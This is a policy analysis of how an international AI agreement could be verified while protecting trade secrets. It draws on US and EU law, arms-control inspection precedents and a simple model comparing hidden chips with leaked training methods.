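When inspectors open a company's records, law and treaty rules have to keep the secrets from spreading. Domestic law mostly acts after a leak, by punishing the official responsible or compensating the company. Earlier arms-control treaties protected secrets better because they let inspectors check things that revealed little, such as the size of a missile or the presence of a banned chemical. An AI agreement could copy this approach for counting chips and checking approved models. It would work much less well for limits on research, because the evidence of a violation is often the trade secret itself.

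### American officials and American secrets

The U.S. *Trade Secrets Act* makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Offenders lose their jobs and can face a fine and up to a year in prison. The same chapter of the U.S. Code allows up to ten years in prison for an official who leaks crop information early.

The Act covers federal officers and employees and a few others, such as company staff on loan to an agency. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant was a federal officer or employee, according to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual. The Act would not cover a Chinese inspector or, normally, an evaluator from a nonprofit such as METR. The Economic Espionage Act applies to anyone and allows up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets for a foreign government, but arms-control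 treaties usually give inspectors immunity from prosecution. The host country could do little more than expel an inspector who stole a secret, and the inspector would still have it.

A company can also ask for money. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay for private property that it takes for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. The law let the agency publish some of the data and use them when judging competitors' products. Whether this was a taking depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto handed the data over:

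| Date of submission | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing about such data | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Only limited protection, with disclosure of safety data | No |

By this reasoning, Congress could avoid many claims by warning AI companies in advance. A licence to run a large data centre might list the records that foreign inspectors would see, and a company that accepted it would have little ground for complaint. But the Court was describing a voluntary exchange, in which Monsanto gave up data to get a pesticide registration. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a comparable benefit, partly because raisins are not dangerous like pesticides. A court would have to decide whether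 permission to run a large AI data centre is more like permission to sell pesticides or permission to sell raisins.

Laws that make companies publish their secrets are riskier. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies submit their ingredient lists for possible publication. The AI Futures Project's plan to publish nearly all AI research would probably face similar lawsuits, at least over methods that companies had already developed.

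The Supreme Court also ruled that Monsanto could not block the pesticide programme while it could still sue for compensation. This suggests that lawsuits might make AI inspections expensive without stopping them. However, compensation would not undo the disclosure of a company's secrets to a competitor. The pesticide law barred the EPA from giving data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent, but an agreement between rival countries would require the US government to let foreign inspectors in.

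### Which records could the government demand?

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, also limits what American inspectors may look at. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, applies it to companies that rent out computing power. Lu concludes that the government could probably make them report who rented the chips, how much computing they bought and when they used it. The companies already record these facts for their own business, and courts give such records little protection. Encrypted training data would probably remain protected, though the courts have not settled this for data in the cloud.

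The Fourth Amendment does not apply to a cloud company that searches its customers' files for its own reasons. If a law forces the company to search, it may become an agent of the government, and the search may need a warrant. One court decided that Google had not become a government agent by scanning for images of child abuse, because the law required it to report the images it found but did not require it to search for them.

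A reporting rule can easily require more than simple facts. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report when foreign customers trained large models that might be useful for cyberattacks. The size of a training run is a simple fact, but to judge what the model might do, a company may have to inspect encrypted data. Lu argues that making companies build tools to decrypt it would probably violate the First Amendment as forced speech. The FBI and Apple fought over this question in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way before the courts could settle the question.

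Courts would therefore probably allow inspectors to collect chip counts, power readings and traffic totals. They are less likely to allow inspectors to open a random sample of customers' conversations for replay. One possible defence comes from *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that a chemical test was not a search if it could reveal only whether a powder was cocaine. Using a sealed computer that reports only whether a record breaks the rules might not count as a search for the same reason. But the computer would still have to read lawful conversations to find the unlawful ones, and a court might consider that a search.

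Lu writes mainly about cloud customers, not about AI companies' own offices and code. Inspectors normally need a business's consent or a warrant to enter, though a warrant for a routine inspection doesn't require evidence of a crime. Industries with a long history of close regulation are an exception, but in 2015 the Supreme Court counted only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards.

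### Regulators' powers in Europe and China

The European Union gives regulators more legal access to AI models than the United States does. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or through independent experts, and may demand access to the source code. It can use this power if a company's documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a large-scale risk. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

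Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act, including outside experts, to protect trade secrets and source code. They may ask only for data they strictly need and must delete it afterwards. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it. In principle, an international inspectorate could start from such an arrangement, though a rival government's promise of confidentiality would be hard to enforce.

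The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and first used them later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first letters to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of letters asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already in use. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, asking them to supply the summaries and explain how they complied with copyright law. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the action without naming the companies.

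These were requests for information, a much milder step than demanding source code. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October the Commission was still reviewing replies, including some from Chinese companies, and that a request does not establish a violation. The Commission could conduct an evaluation next, according to Mondaq.

The European Commission is preparing for closer checks. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is building secure test environments so that it can examine models itself, and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission's *Call for participants* also asks experts to advise on embedded evaluations. But these inspection powers apply to particular models and their developers, and do not give the Commission a count of every chip or a record of everything the chips have run.

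China's 2023 rules on generative AI services let regulators inspect algorithms, training data and how people labelled it, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. The rules also require officials to keep trade secrets confidential. Zhao does not say how often regulators have used these powers.

The Chinese rules apply when a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China, so they may not cover a model that stays inside a laboratory. Zhao adds that merely publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as offering a service. A newer Chinese framework recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is only guidance and gives outside evaluators no legal right to continuing access.

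Neither the US nor the Chinese government would be reassured by the other's legal powers over its own companies. If a regulator in Beijing reads a Chinese company's training code, Washington learns nothing it can rely on. These powers would still help to carry out an agreement, since each government could order its companies to keep records, admit inspectors and answer questions.

### Is tracking chips mass surveillance?

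Some readers of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, objected that tracking AI chips would create an "Orwellian dystopia". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules would apply to chip factories, large buyers and data centres. He compares them with American rules for potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register, accept inspections and guard their stock. An H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, too much to put in a phone or laptop. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, more than any government could use secretly.

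Alexander points out that much of this regulation already exists. In January 2026, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, the US government required chip makers to check their customers' identities and send the chips to an outside laboratory for testing. He expects Plan A to move the chip industry from about average to among the most heavily regulated 5% of American industries. This figure is pessimistic, since his own estimates ran only from the 40th to the 75th percentile.

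He concedes some real losses of freedom. Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If production of phones and computers neared double its current level, governments might also tax these devices until manufacturers redesigned the chips so they could not train AI.

This is a good answer to the fear that inspectors will search people's laptops, but a weaker one to concerns about what people type into AI models. The comparison with medicines is less reassuring on that point, because pharmacies enter each sale of these drugs into a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Replay would require operators to store people's conversations for weeks so that inspectors could check a sample. Alexander says that Plan A calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AI, but an operator that keeps no records has nothing to replay. A regime would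 have to give up either replay or zero data retention, or settle for keeping encrypted records for a short time.

### Watching the factory gate

Inspectors have worked at sites that hold military and industrial secrets before. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Harack and colleagues say new ways of verifying missiles helped make the treaty possible.

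A factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that it allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike, so a banned missile might have left the factory in a permitted missile's canister.

From 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived near the Votkinsk factory and watched its gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The inspectors could not wander around inside, but they could measure vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and have a few canisters opened each year. The Americans at Votkinsk also had an X-ray machine, meant to show only enough of a missile to tell the two types apart.

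Even this limited view caused a dispute. In March 1990 the Soviets sent three missiles out of the gate without letting the Americans X-ray them, because they feared the machine would reveal more than the treaty allowed. The two sides then agreed on procedures, and American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until 2009, in later years under the START treaty.

Inspectors at a gate can only check what passes through it. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty. The missile had no connection to Votkinsk, the Russian plant whose gate American inspectors had monitored under the treaty. Russia denied the accusation, and the treaty's inspections could not settle the dispute because they had ended in 2001. The treaty collapsed in 2019.

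A network tap is the nearest equivalent to the gate at Votkinsk, because it lets inspectors check what leaves a site without seeing the work inside. But an SS-20 was about 16 metres long, so inspectors could ignore anything smaller than a missile. A description of a training method fits in 10 kilobytes, and a data centre sends out vast numbers of messages that size.

### Covering the equipment

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets inspectors go inside facilities. Many inspections take place at ordinary chemical plants whose owners worry about competitors learning their processes, so the treaty has to protect trade secrets. Under its "managed access" rules, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It may also limit inspectors to a random selection of buildings or admit only certain team members to a room. If the host restricts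 access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that nothing forbidden is there.

Chemical samples could reveal a secret formula, so the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected country limit the analysis to whether banned or controlled chemicals are present. The inspectors' instrument can compare a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and display only the matches. When the US Senate approved the treaty, it barred sending samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories.

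Information that leaves the site falls under a separate annex on confidentiality. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, classifies this information and gives staff access only to what they need. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The OPCW is not liable if an employee breaks the rules, although its director-general can discipline the offender and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. American law provides a partial remedy by letting companies seek compensation from the US government for takings by the international inspectors.

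The OPCW has carried out thousands of inspections at industrial sites under these rules, and no major theft of a company's secrets by its inspectors seems to have become public. That is encouraging, but a successful theft might never become known. The treaty has a worse record on hidden weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using chemical weapons.

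Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a surprise inspection of any suspicious site in another member country, but none did so in the treaty's first quarter-century. The host may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors enter the country to let them inside the site's perimeter. This delay does limited harm to a search for chemicals, which can leave traces in soil and pipes, but it could ruin an inspection of a data centre. Amodo Design estimates that an operator could overwrite the memory of a rack of chips in 43 minutes, so 108 hours would be enough for more than 100 wipes.

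Managed access would work for some parts of an AI inspection. An operator could cover screens while inspectors counted chips, or keep inspectors out of rooms that held no computers. But if the rule concerns what a company trains its models to do, covering the training code to protect trade secrets also hides the evidence inspectors need. Chemical inspections usually avoid this problem, because a plant can hide its recipe and still show that it makes no nerve gas.

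### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Inspecting nuclear warheads poses a similar problem, because a measurement good enough to prove that a warhead is genuine may also reveal its design. Researchers have tried two ways to prevent this.

An information barrier is a device in which a detector measures the radiation from a closed container and a simple computer shows inspectors only the answer to an agreed question. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002. A device could check, for example, whether a container held more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium, then turn on a green or red light. The project ended without putting the devices into routine use. Each side has to trust the electronics that control the light, and Cankaya lets each side bring its own machines because of the same difficulty.

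The second approach removes most of the electronics. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a zero-knowledge method in 2014 that compares a warhead with one already accepted as genuine, perhaps because inspectors picked it at random from a deployed missile. A beam of neutrons passes through the object into a row of detectors. The pattern of counts would reveal the design, so the host secretly loads each detector with the opposite pattern beforehand:

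preload = *N* − *t*, final count = *N* − *t* + *m*

Here *N* is a number that both sides know, *t* is the count expected from the genuine warhead, and *m* is the count from the object under test. If the object is genuine, *m* equals *t* apart from random variation, and every detector ends at about *N*. Suppose *N* is 1,000 and a genuine warhead would add about 300, 700 and 500 neutrons to three detectors. The host preloads them with 700, 300 and 500, so a genuine warhead brings all three to about 1,000. A fake that let 900 neutrons through to the second detector would bring that detector to 1,200.

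The host could cheat by preloading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the accepted warhead and which on the other object. If one set suits only the fake, the inspector has a 50% chance of exposing the trick in each round. After ten independent rounds, the host's chance of going undetected would be less than one in 1,000.

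In 2016 Goldston, Glaser and other researchers tested the idea on arrangements of metal cubes and could tell matching patterns from different ones without recording the pattern. No treaty has used it to verify real warheads. The method protects the secret only if the object is genuine and the host has set up the detectors correctly. Mismatched detector counts reveal something about the difference, much as a failed replay could expose an honest operator's records.

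### Spies among the inspectors

The best-documented misuse of an inspection happened in Iraq, where a United Nations commission called UNSCOM searched for banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the inspectors' remote cameras, and had used it to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without telling the UN. The scandal helped discredit UNSCOM, which the Security Council replaced that December.

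The parallel with AI is close, because verifiers would again install equipment at a rival's most sensitive sites. This parallel supports Cankaya's position that the operator must be able to check everything a monitoring device sends out. Iraq could not demand such safeguards because it had lost a war, but the United States and China could.

Secrecy agreements have failed too. In 2019 someone leaked internal OPCW documents about a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, and an inquiry concluded that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. The documents concerned the OPCW's own investigation, not a company's secrets, but the case shows that experienced inspectors may break their promises even without a foreign government's involvement.

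### What an inspector can carry away

The warhead methods suit an approved list because comparing a model's hash with the one on the list also gives a yes-or-no answer. Permitted research has no equivalent reference, since each experiment is different and somebody has to judge its purpose.

Secrets from an AI company would also be easier to use than those from a missile factory. An American inspector who glimpsed a Soviet missile could not build one from memory, and even complete drawings would have helped little without factories and years of testing. A researcher who learns a training method from an inspector may be able to try it the next day. Using the method still requires AI chips, so a stolen idea would be most valuable to a government that already had many.

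AI secrets go out of date quickly, so they need protection for less time. At the rate of progress that RAND reports, a five-year-old method would need about 180 times as much computing as a new one for the same result. The OPCW asks its former staff to keep silent for five years, which would be long enough for most training methods if inspectors kept their promise. However, inspectors from a rival state would be under pressure to break it from the start.

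## What are the secrets worth, and how do they trade against coverage?

A leaked training method helps its recipient as extra chips would, because the recipient can train a better model on the same computers. The method's value depends on how quickly methods improve and how many chips the recipient already has. On the usual estimates, a verifier could hold back a secret project more by finding its chips than by keeping other people's methods from it. The opposite is true if methods improve much faster than estimated or stay secret for many years.

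### How fast do methods improve?

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by the computing it saves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains effective compute, which is the amount of computing in a training run multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given test score, a company that adopts it doubles its effective compute without buying more chips.

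Estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Gain per year | What it measures | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance, in language models from 2012 to 2023 | 9-fold |
| 4.5- to 6.3-fold | A forecaster's judgement of overall progress, with a little weight on mathematics and coding | 20- to 40-fold |
| 16- to 60-fold | Computing that a later model needs to match what an earlier model could already do | 256- to 3,600-fold |

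The threefold figure, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use, predates models that reason at length before answering, so it may be too low for recent years. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates about 4.5-fold. Adjusting for methods that help more as training runs grow would raise this to 6.3-fold, but the paper describes that adjustment as highly uncertain.

One objection to the highest estimates is that they depend heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of computing. Almost any well-made model that later matched them would therefore look like a breakthrough in efficiency. But a hidden project might aim only to match last year's best model, and in that case how fast developers can catch up is closer to what a verifier needs to know.

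The price of computing power gives a rough value for stolen methods. The New Carlisle data centre cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. If methods improve threefold in a year, a hidden project with 330,000 H100-equivalents that stole a year's worth of them could do the work of 990,000. Buying the extra 660,000 would have cost about $33 billion. The same theft would save a group with 1,000 H100-equivalents about $100 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a thief who lacks the means to use a method could still sell it to someone who has them.

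They also compare stolen methods with stolen weights. Weights give the thief one working model immediately, while a method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes language models more useful by training them on people's preferences. A company that had stolen it before publication would not have gained a finished model, but could have improved each of its later ones.

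### How far behind are the competitors?

A leak does less damage if competitors would soon have the same methods anyway. The best evidence on this is how far open-weight models lag behind the leading companies' models, which are mostly closed. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of capabilities, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a similar lag in June. The open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, although the best closed model was well ahead of both.

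Other comparisons give longer lags. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills and about seven months in following furniture assembly from photographs. Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, which makes the gap look smaller. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost half. On that basis, a lag measured at four months would be closer to eight.

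These lags are in what released models can do, which better methods only partly explain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that computing for frontier training grows about fivefold a year, on top of the threefold gain from methods. Together these raise effective compute about 15-fold a year, so a four-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 2.5-fold and an eight-month lag to about sixfold. Yet in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). This spending includes serving customers, so the comparison is loose, but companies with fewer chips seem to make up some of the difference through efficient methods or copying.

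### How much leaks already?

Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs. Epoch AI notes that some move from companies with many chips to companies with fewer, for example from OpenAI to Mistral in France. Others move the opposite way, so the companies with many chips also gain methods.

Competitors can also work out how to do something once they know it is possible. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power.

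In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them while secretly working with companies in China. Court cases are a poor guide to how often employees steal secrets, because someone who memorises a training trick and describes it in conversation leaves no trail. AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, predicted that rivals would steal AI models and that valuable algorithmic secrets would also leak.

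A competitor doesn't need to know the method if it can copy the results. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a stronger model and trains its own model on them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. According to ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, the White House's science director later accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, but published no proof. Moonshot replied that the 37 days between the two releases were not enough to train such a model.

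Distillation needs little text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs several-fold. It works less well for very small models. On a test of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

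Epoch AI doubts that all this copying makes up for a tenfold gap in computing power. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests they have to work out a lot for themselves.

### Would inspectors make much difference?

AI Frontiers defends whole-lab inspection by arguing that rivals can steal the secrets anyway. It points to employees who move between companies and share breakthroughs on internal chat, insiders a government could bribe or coerce, and spyware in the hardware supply chain. It expects a rival's methods to reach the same level with or without inspectors.

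The short lags are consistent with this claim, but also with competitors making the same discoveries independently or copying the leaders' outputs. If spies do take most secrets today, a sealed site would leak less than the companies do now. Choosing open inspection would mean giving up that improvement, which is a loss even if leakage stays at today's level.

The damage from inspections depends on how much inspectors leak beyond what spies would have obtained anyway. Suppose secret methods have made training nine times as efficient, and inspectors bring the leaked share of this gain to 80%. If spies would have obtained 70% anyway, the inspectors increase a hidden project's effective compute by only 25%. If spies would have obtained 50%, the inspectors nearly double it, and if spies would have obtained 10%, they multiply it by almost five. These figures treat the gain as a series of multiplications,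 as the model below explains. Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth.

Inspectors could also make secrets leak sooner. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a project that receives each method a year late has methods one-third as efficient as the latest. If inspectors cut that delay to a month, the project's effective compute would rise 2.7-fold, even though the same methods would have leaked eventually. Inspectors are likely to be faster and more thorough than spies, since they would also see from the experiment logs which ideas failed.

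Secrets may also leak less in the future than they do today. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that AI systems could keep secrets better than human employees. If AI agents did most of the research, perhaps only a few dozen people would know the methods, and spies would have fewer people to recruit. An inspector who could read everything would then be one of the largest remaining sources of leaks, so AI Frontiers' argument gets weaker as companies automate their research.

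### Hidden chips against leaked methods

A small model can compare the danger from missing chips with the danger from leaked methods. It is this reference's own illustration, not a published forecast. A hidden project's effective compute is

*h* × *A*^*f*

where *h* is the share of the world's AI computing that is hidden, *A* is the efficiency gain from secret methods and *f* is the share of that gain that leaks. The result is a percentage of what all the world's AI chips could do with the old methods.

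The formula uses an exponent because efficiency gains multiply. A ninefold gain might consist of two discoveries that each make training three times as efficient. If one leaks, the project gets half of the progress and becomes 9^0.5 = 3 times as efficient.

The table assumes threefold progress each year for two years, so *A* is 9. The hidden shares and leak shares come from the AI Futures Project's estimates, described earlier.

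| Hidden share of computing | Sealed site, 14% leaks | Filtered reports, 47% leaks | Nearly everything published, 67% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| 0.75% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| 0.25% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Cutting the hidden share of the world's computing from 1.5% to 0.1% reduces the project's effective compute 15-fold in every column. Sealing the site instead of publishing its methods reduces it only about threefold. A project with 0.1% of the world's computing and all the published methods would therefore have about a fifth as much effective compute as one with 1.5% that learned only what leaked from a sealed site.

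This comparison slightly understates the case for secrecy. The 1.5% and 0.1% figures are roughly the two ends of an uncertain estimate, and better inspections might not lower the hidden share from one to the other. If they only halved it, sealing the site would help more. Inspectors would have to cut it from 1.5% to about 0.5% to match the benefit of sealing.

The order also depends on *A*. Sealing the site beats a 15-fold cut in hidden chips once *A* exceeds about 165, and how soon that happens depends on the rate of progress:

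| Gain from methods per year | Benefit of sealing instead of publishing, after two years | Years until sealing is worth more than a 15-fold cut in hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold, if an agreement slows research | 1.5-fold | 12.6 |
| 3-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.7 |
| 6.3-fold | 7-fold | 2.8 |
| 16-fold | 19-fold | 1.8 |
| 60-fold | 77-fold | 1.2 |

An agreement meant to last until 2040 would pass the threshold long before it ended if methods kept improving threefold a year and stayed secret throughout, but few methods would stay secret that long. If outsiders rediscovered every method within two years, *A* would never exceed two years' progress, and sealing would remain less valuable than a 15-fold cut in hidden chips unless methods improved almost 13-fold a year.

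### What could make these numbers wrong?

The largest simplification is the assumption that the hidden project learns nothing from its own country's companies. A Chinese government running a secret data centre could give it everything Chinese researchers knew, so American secrets would matter only where America was ahead. If America's whole seven-month lead came from better methods, and these improved threefold a year, *A* would be about 1.9 instead of 9, and sealing American research instead of publishing it would help only 1.4-fold. The two-year figure fits better if all frontier research takes place at sealed sites that neither government can learn from, or if the hidden project belongs to a country with little AI research of its own.

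The model also assumes that small projects gain as much from a method as large ones, but they may gain less. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* attributes much of this difference to better methods, but finds that the most important ones work best at large scale. If a hidden project could use only half of each leaked gain, measured the same way as *f*, the benefit of sealing the site would fall from 3.2-fold to 1.8-fold.

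On the other hand, a hidden project would struggle to replace the methods that it failed to steal. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models progress in methods with an equation from the economics of research:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

where *E* is the computing spent on experiments, and *β* and *λ* are positive numbers. If *λ* were 0.5, a value chosen here only as an example, a project with 1.5% of another's experimental computing would improve the same methods about 12% as fast. The fewer chips a project has, the more it relies on other people's discoveries.

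The model also leaves out distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. As long as customers can use the best approved AI models, people working for a hidden project can become customers too and collect answers to train on. If this made the project three times as efficient, every figure in the first table would triple, but the order of the options would stay the same. Stolen weights would do more damage, because the project could skip training and run the stolen AI model immediately.

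Finally, the leak shares are rough guesses. If a sealed site leaked 40% instead of 14%, it would be only 1.8 times better than publishing.

### When is it worth letting inspectors read more?

Searching for hidden chips reveals almost nothing about how anyone trains a model, so governments mostly do not have to give up secrets for it. They have to choose between secrecy and certainty in the data centres they already know about, where giving inspectors more access exposes more secrets but makes it harder for an operator to disguise unapproved training as approved work.

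To include this, let *u* be the share of the world's AI computing that operators could divert to secret training at known sites without the verifier noticing. The total danger becomes

(*h* + *u*) × *A*^*f*

Suppose that monitoring devices reveal no methods but ordinary espionage leaks 30% of the gain, and that inspectors who read the code raise this to 47% while cutting *u* by nine-tenths. Both the 30% and the cut in *u* are assumptions. With *A* at 9, two cases give opposite answers:

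| Where the missing computing is | Devices only | Devices and inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly at known sites (*h* is 0.5%, *u* falls from 2% to 0.2%) | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Mostly at hidden sites (*h* is 1.5%, *u* falls from 0.5% to 0.05%) | 3.9% | 4.4% |

In the first case, the inspectors find more than they give away. In the second, most of the missing chips are at sites the inspectors never visit, and what they learn elsewhere helps whoever is running those chips.

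How much code is worth reading therefore depends on how good the devices are. If a traffic limit slowed secret training only tenfold, *u* would be around 10%, and almost any competent inspection would be worth the secrets it leaked. If the limit slowed training 1,000-fold, *u* would be about 0.1%, and reading code could hardly reduce the danger further. Better devices would protect secrets mainly by making it unnecessary to show them to anyone.

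### Stopping the research instead

An agreement could avoid most of this problem by banning large-scale AI research. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a small fraction of what the largest models of 2025 used. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to go into monitored facilities. The AI Futures Project's scenario includes a similar halt of about six months in 2029.

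Inspectors could check a halt to research without reading any code, so companies would keep the secrets they already had. Few new ones would appear, so *A* in the model would stop growing. If the leading companies were four months ahead when research stopped, their unpublished methods might multiply effective compute by 1.4. Even if all those methods leaked, a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would have only the effective compute of one with about 2.2%. That is close to the figure for a sealed site after two years of continued research, but a halt wouldn't require confining anyone.

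But a halt relies heavily on finding hidden chips. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. A hidden project with 22,000 H100s, or 0.1% of the 2025 stock, would need about 32 hours, and one with 330,000 would need about two hours. A halt would also give a successful cheater a greater advantage. A small secret project would probably stay behind the declared companies if they kept improving their models, but it may overtake them if they stop.

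MIRI's draft would also restrict research into more efficient methods. Inspectors could not check compliance with this restriction by counting chips, because people can do some of the research on paper or on too few machines to require declaration. Over a long halt, discoveries from such research would gradually reduce the number of chips a hidden project needed.

### The options compared

| Option | Rule it can enforce | Data inspectors see | Likely leakage of methods | Readiness |
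|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, checked by counting chips | No large-scale AI research | Chip records, sites, power use | Almost none from inspection | Mostly familiar methods; no worldwide chip register yet |
| Traffic limits and memory wipes | No large training runs at inference sites | Traffic totals, hashes | Almost none | Calculations and small experiments |
| Replay in an isolated room | Only approved models run | Inference code, random records inside the room | Architecture and some efficiency methods | Parts tested, whole system unbuilt |
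| Sealed research site | Limits on kinds of research | Nearly everything, but inspectors cannot leave | About 14% | Never tried |
| Filtered reports | Limits on kinds of research | Nearly everything, and inspectors go home | About 47%, perhaps more to the inspectors' governments | Limited voluntary audits exist |
| Whole-lab inspection | Limits on kinds of research | Code, messages, logs, interviews | No estimate; most methods could reach the other government | Few new devices, but rivals must agree |
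| Nearly all research published | Limits on kinds of research, with outside help | The public sees nearly everything except weights and some data | About 67% | Needs new laws and trustworthy logging |

The first three options reveal few secrets because inspectors check only what the chips do, not what the research is for. A government that wants both strict secrecy and detailed limits on research can choose only the sealed site.

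Governments could combine these approaches by having most AI computing run approved models under replay and traffic limits, while a few research sites accept inspectors. The inspectors would still learn the research methods, but far fewer companies and customers would have to open their records.

### What happens to investment and the race?

A company has less reason to pay for research if competitors can read the results. Epoch AI regards research costs as the main reason AI companies do not yet make a profit, so companies would be strongly tempted to wait for someone else's discovery. The discoverer would keep a small head start, because competitors would still have to train a new model. If training took three months and methods improved threefold a year, the head start would equal about 30% more effective compute.

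Governments that want to slow AI down may welcome lower investment, but they would be less pleased if companies also stopped looking for cheaper ways to run approved models or for better medical models. A government could fund such research itself, but it would then have to decide which projects to fund.

The AI Futures Project is probably right that publication would weaken the race for better methods. However, its plan keeps some training data secret and does not give everyone the same number of chips, so companies might compete harder for data and chips instead. Epoch AI points out that leading companies also copy from smaller ones, and that some discoveries help most in very large training runs. Publishing every method could therefore put the companies with the most chips further ahead. The AI Futures Project hopes that it would instead let other companies and countries catch up and prevent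 anyone from gaining too much power.

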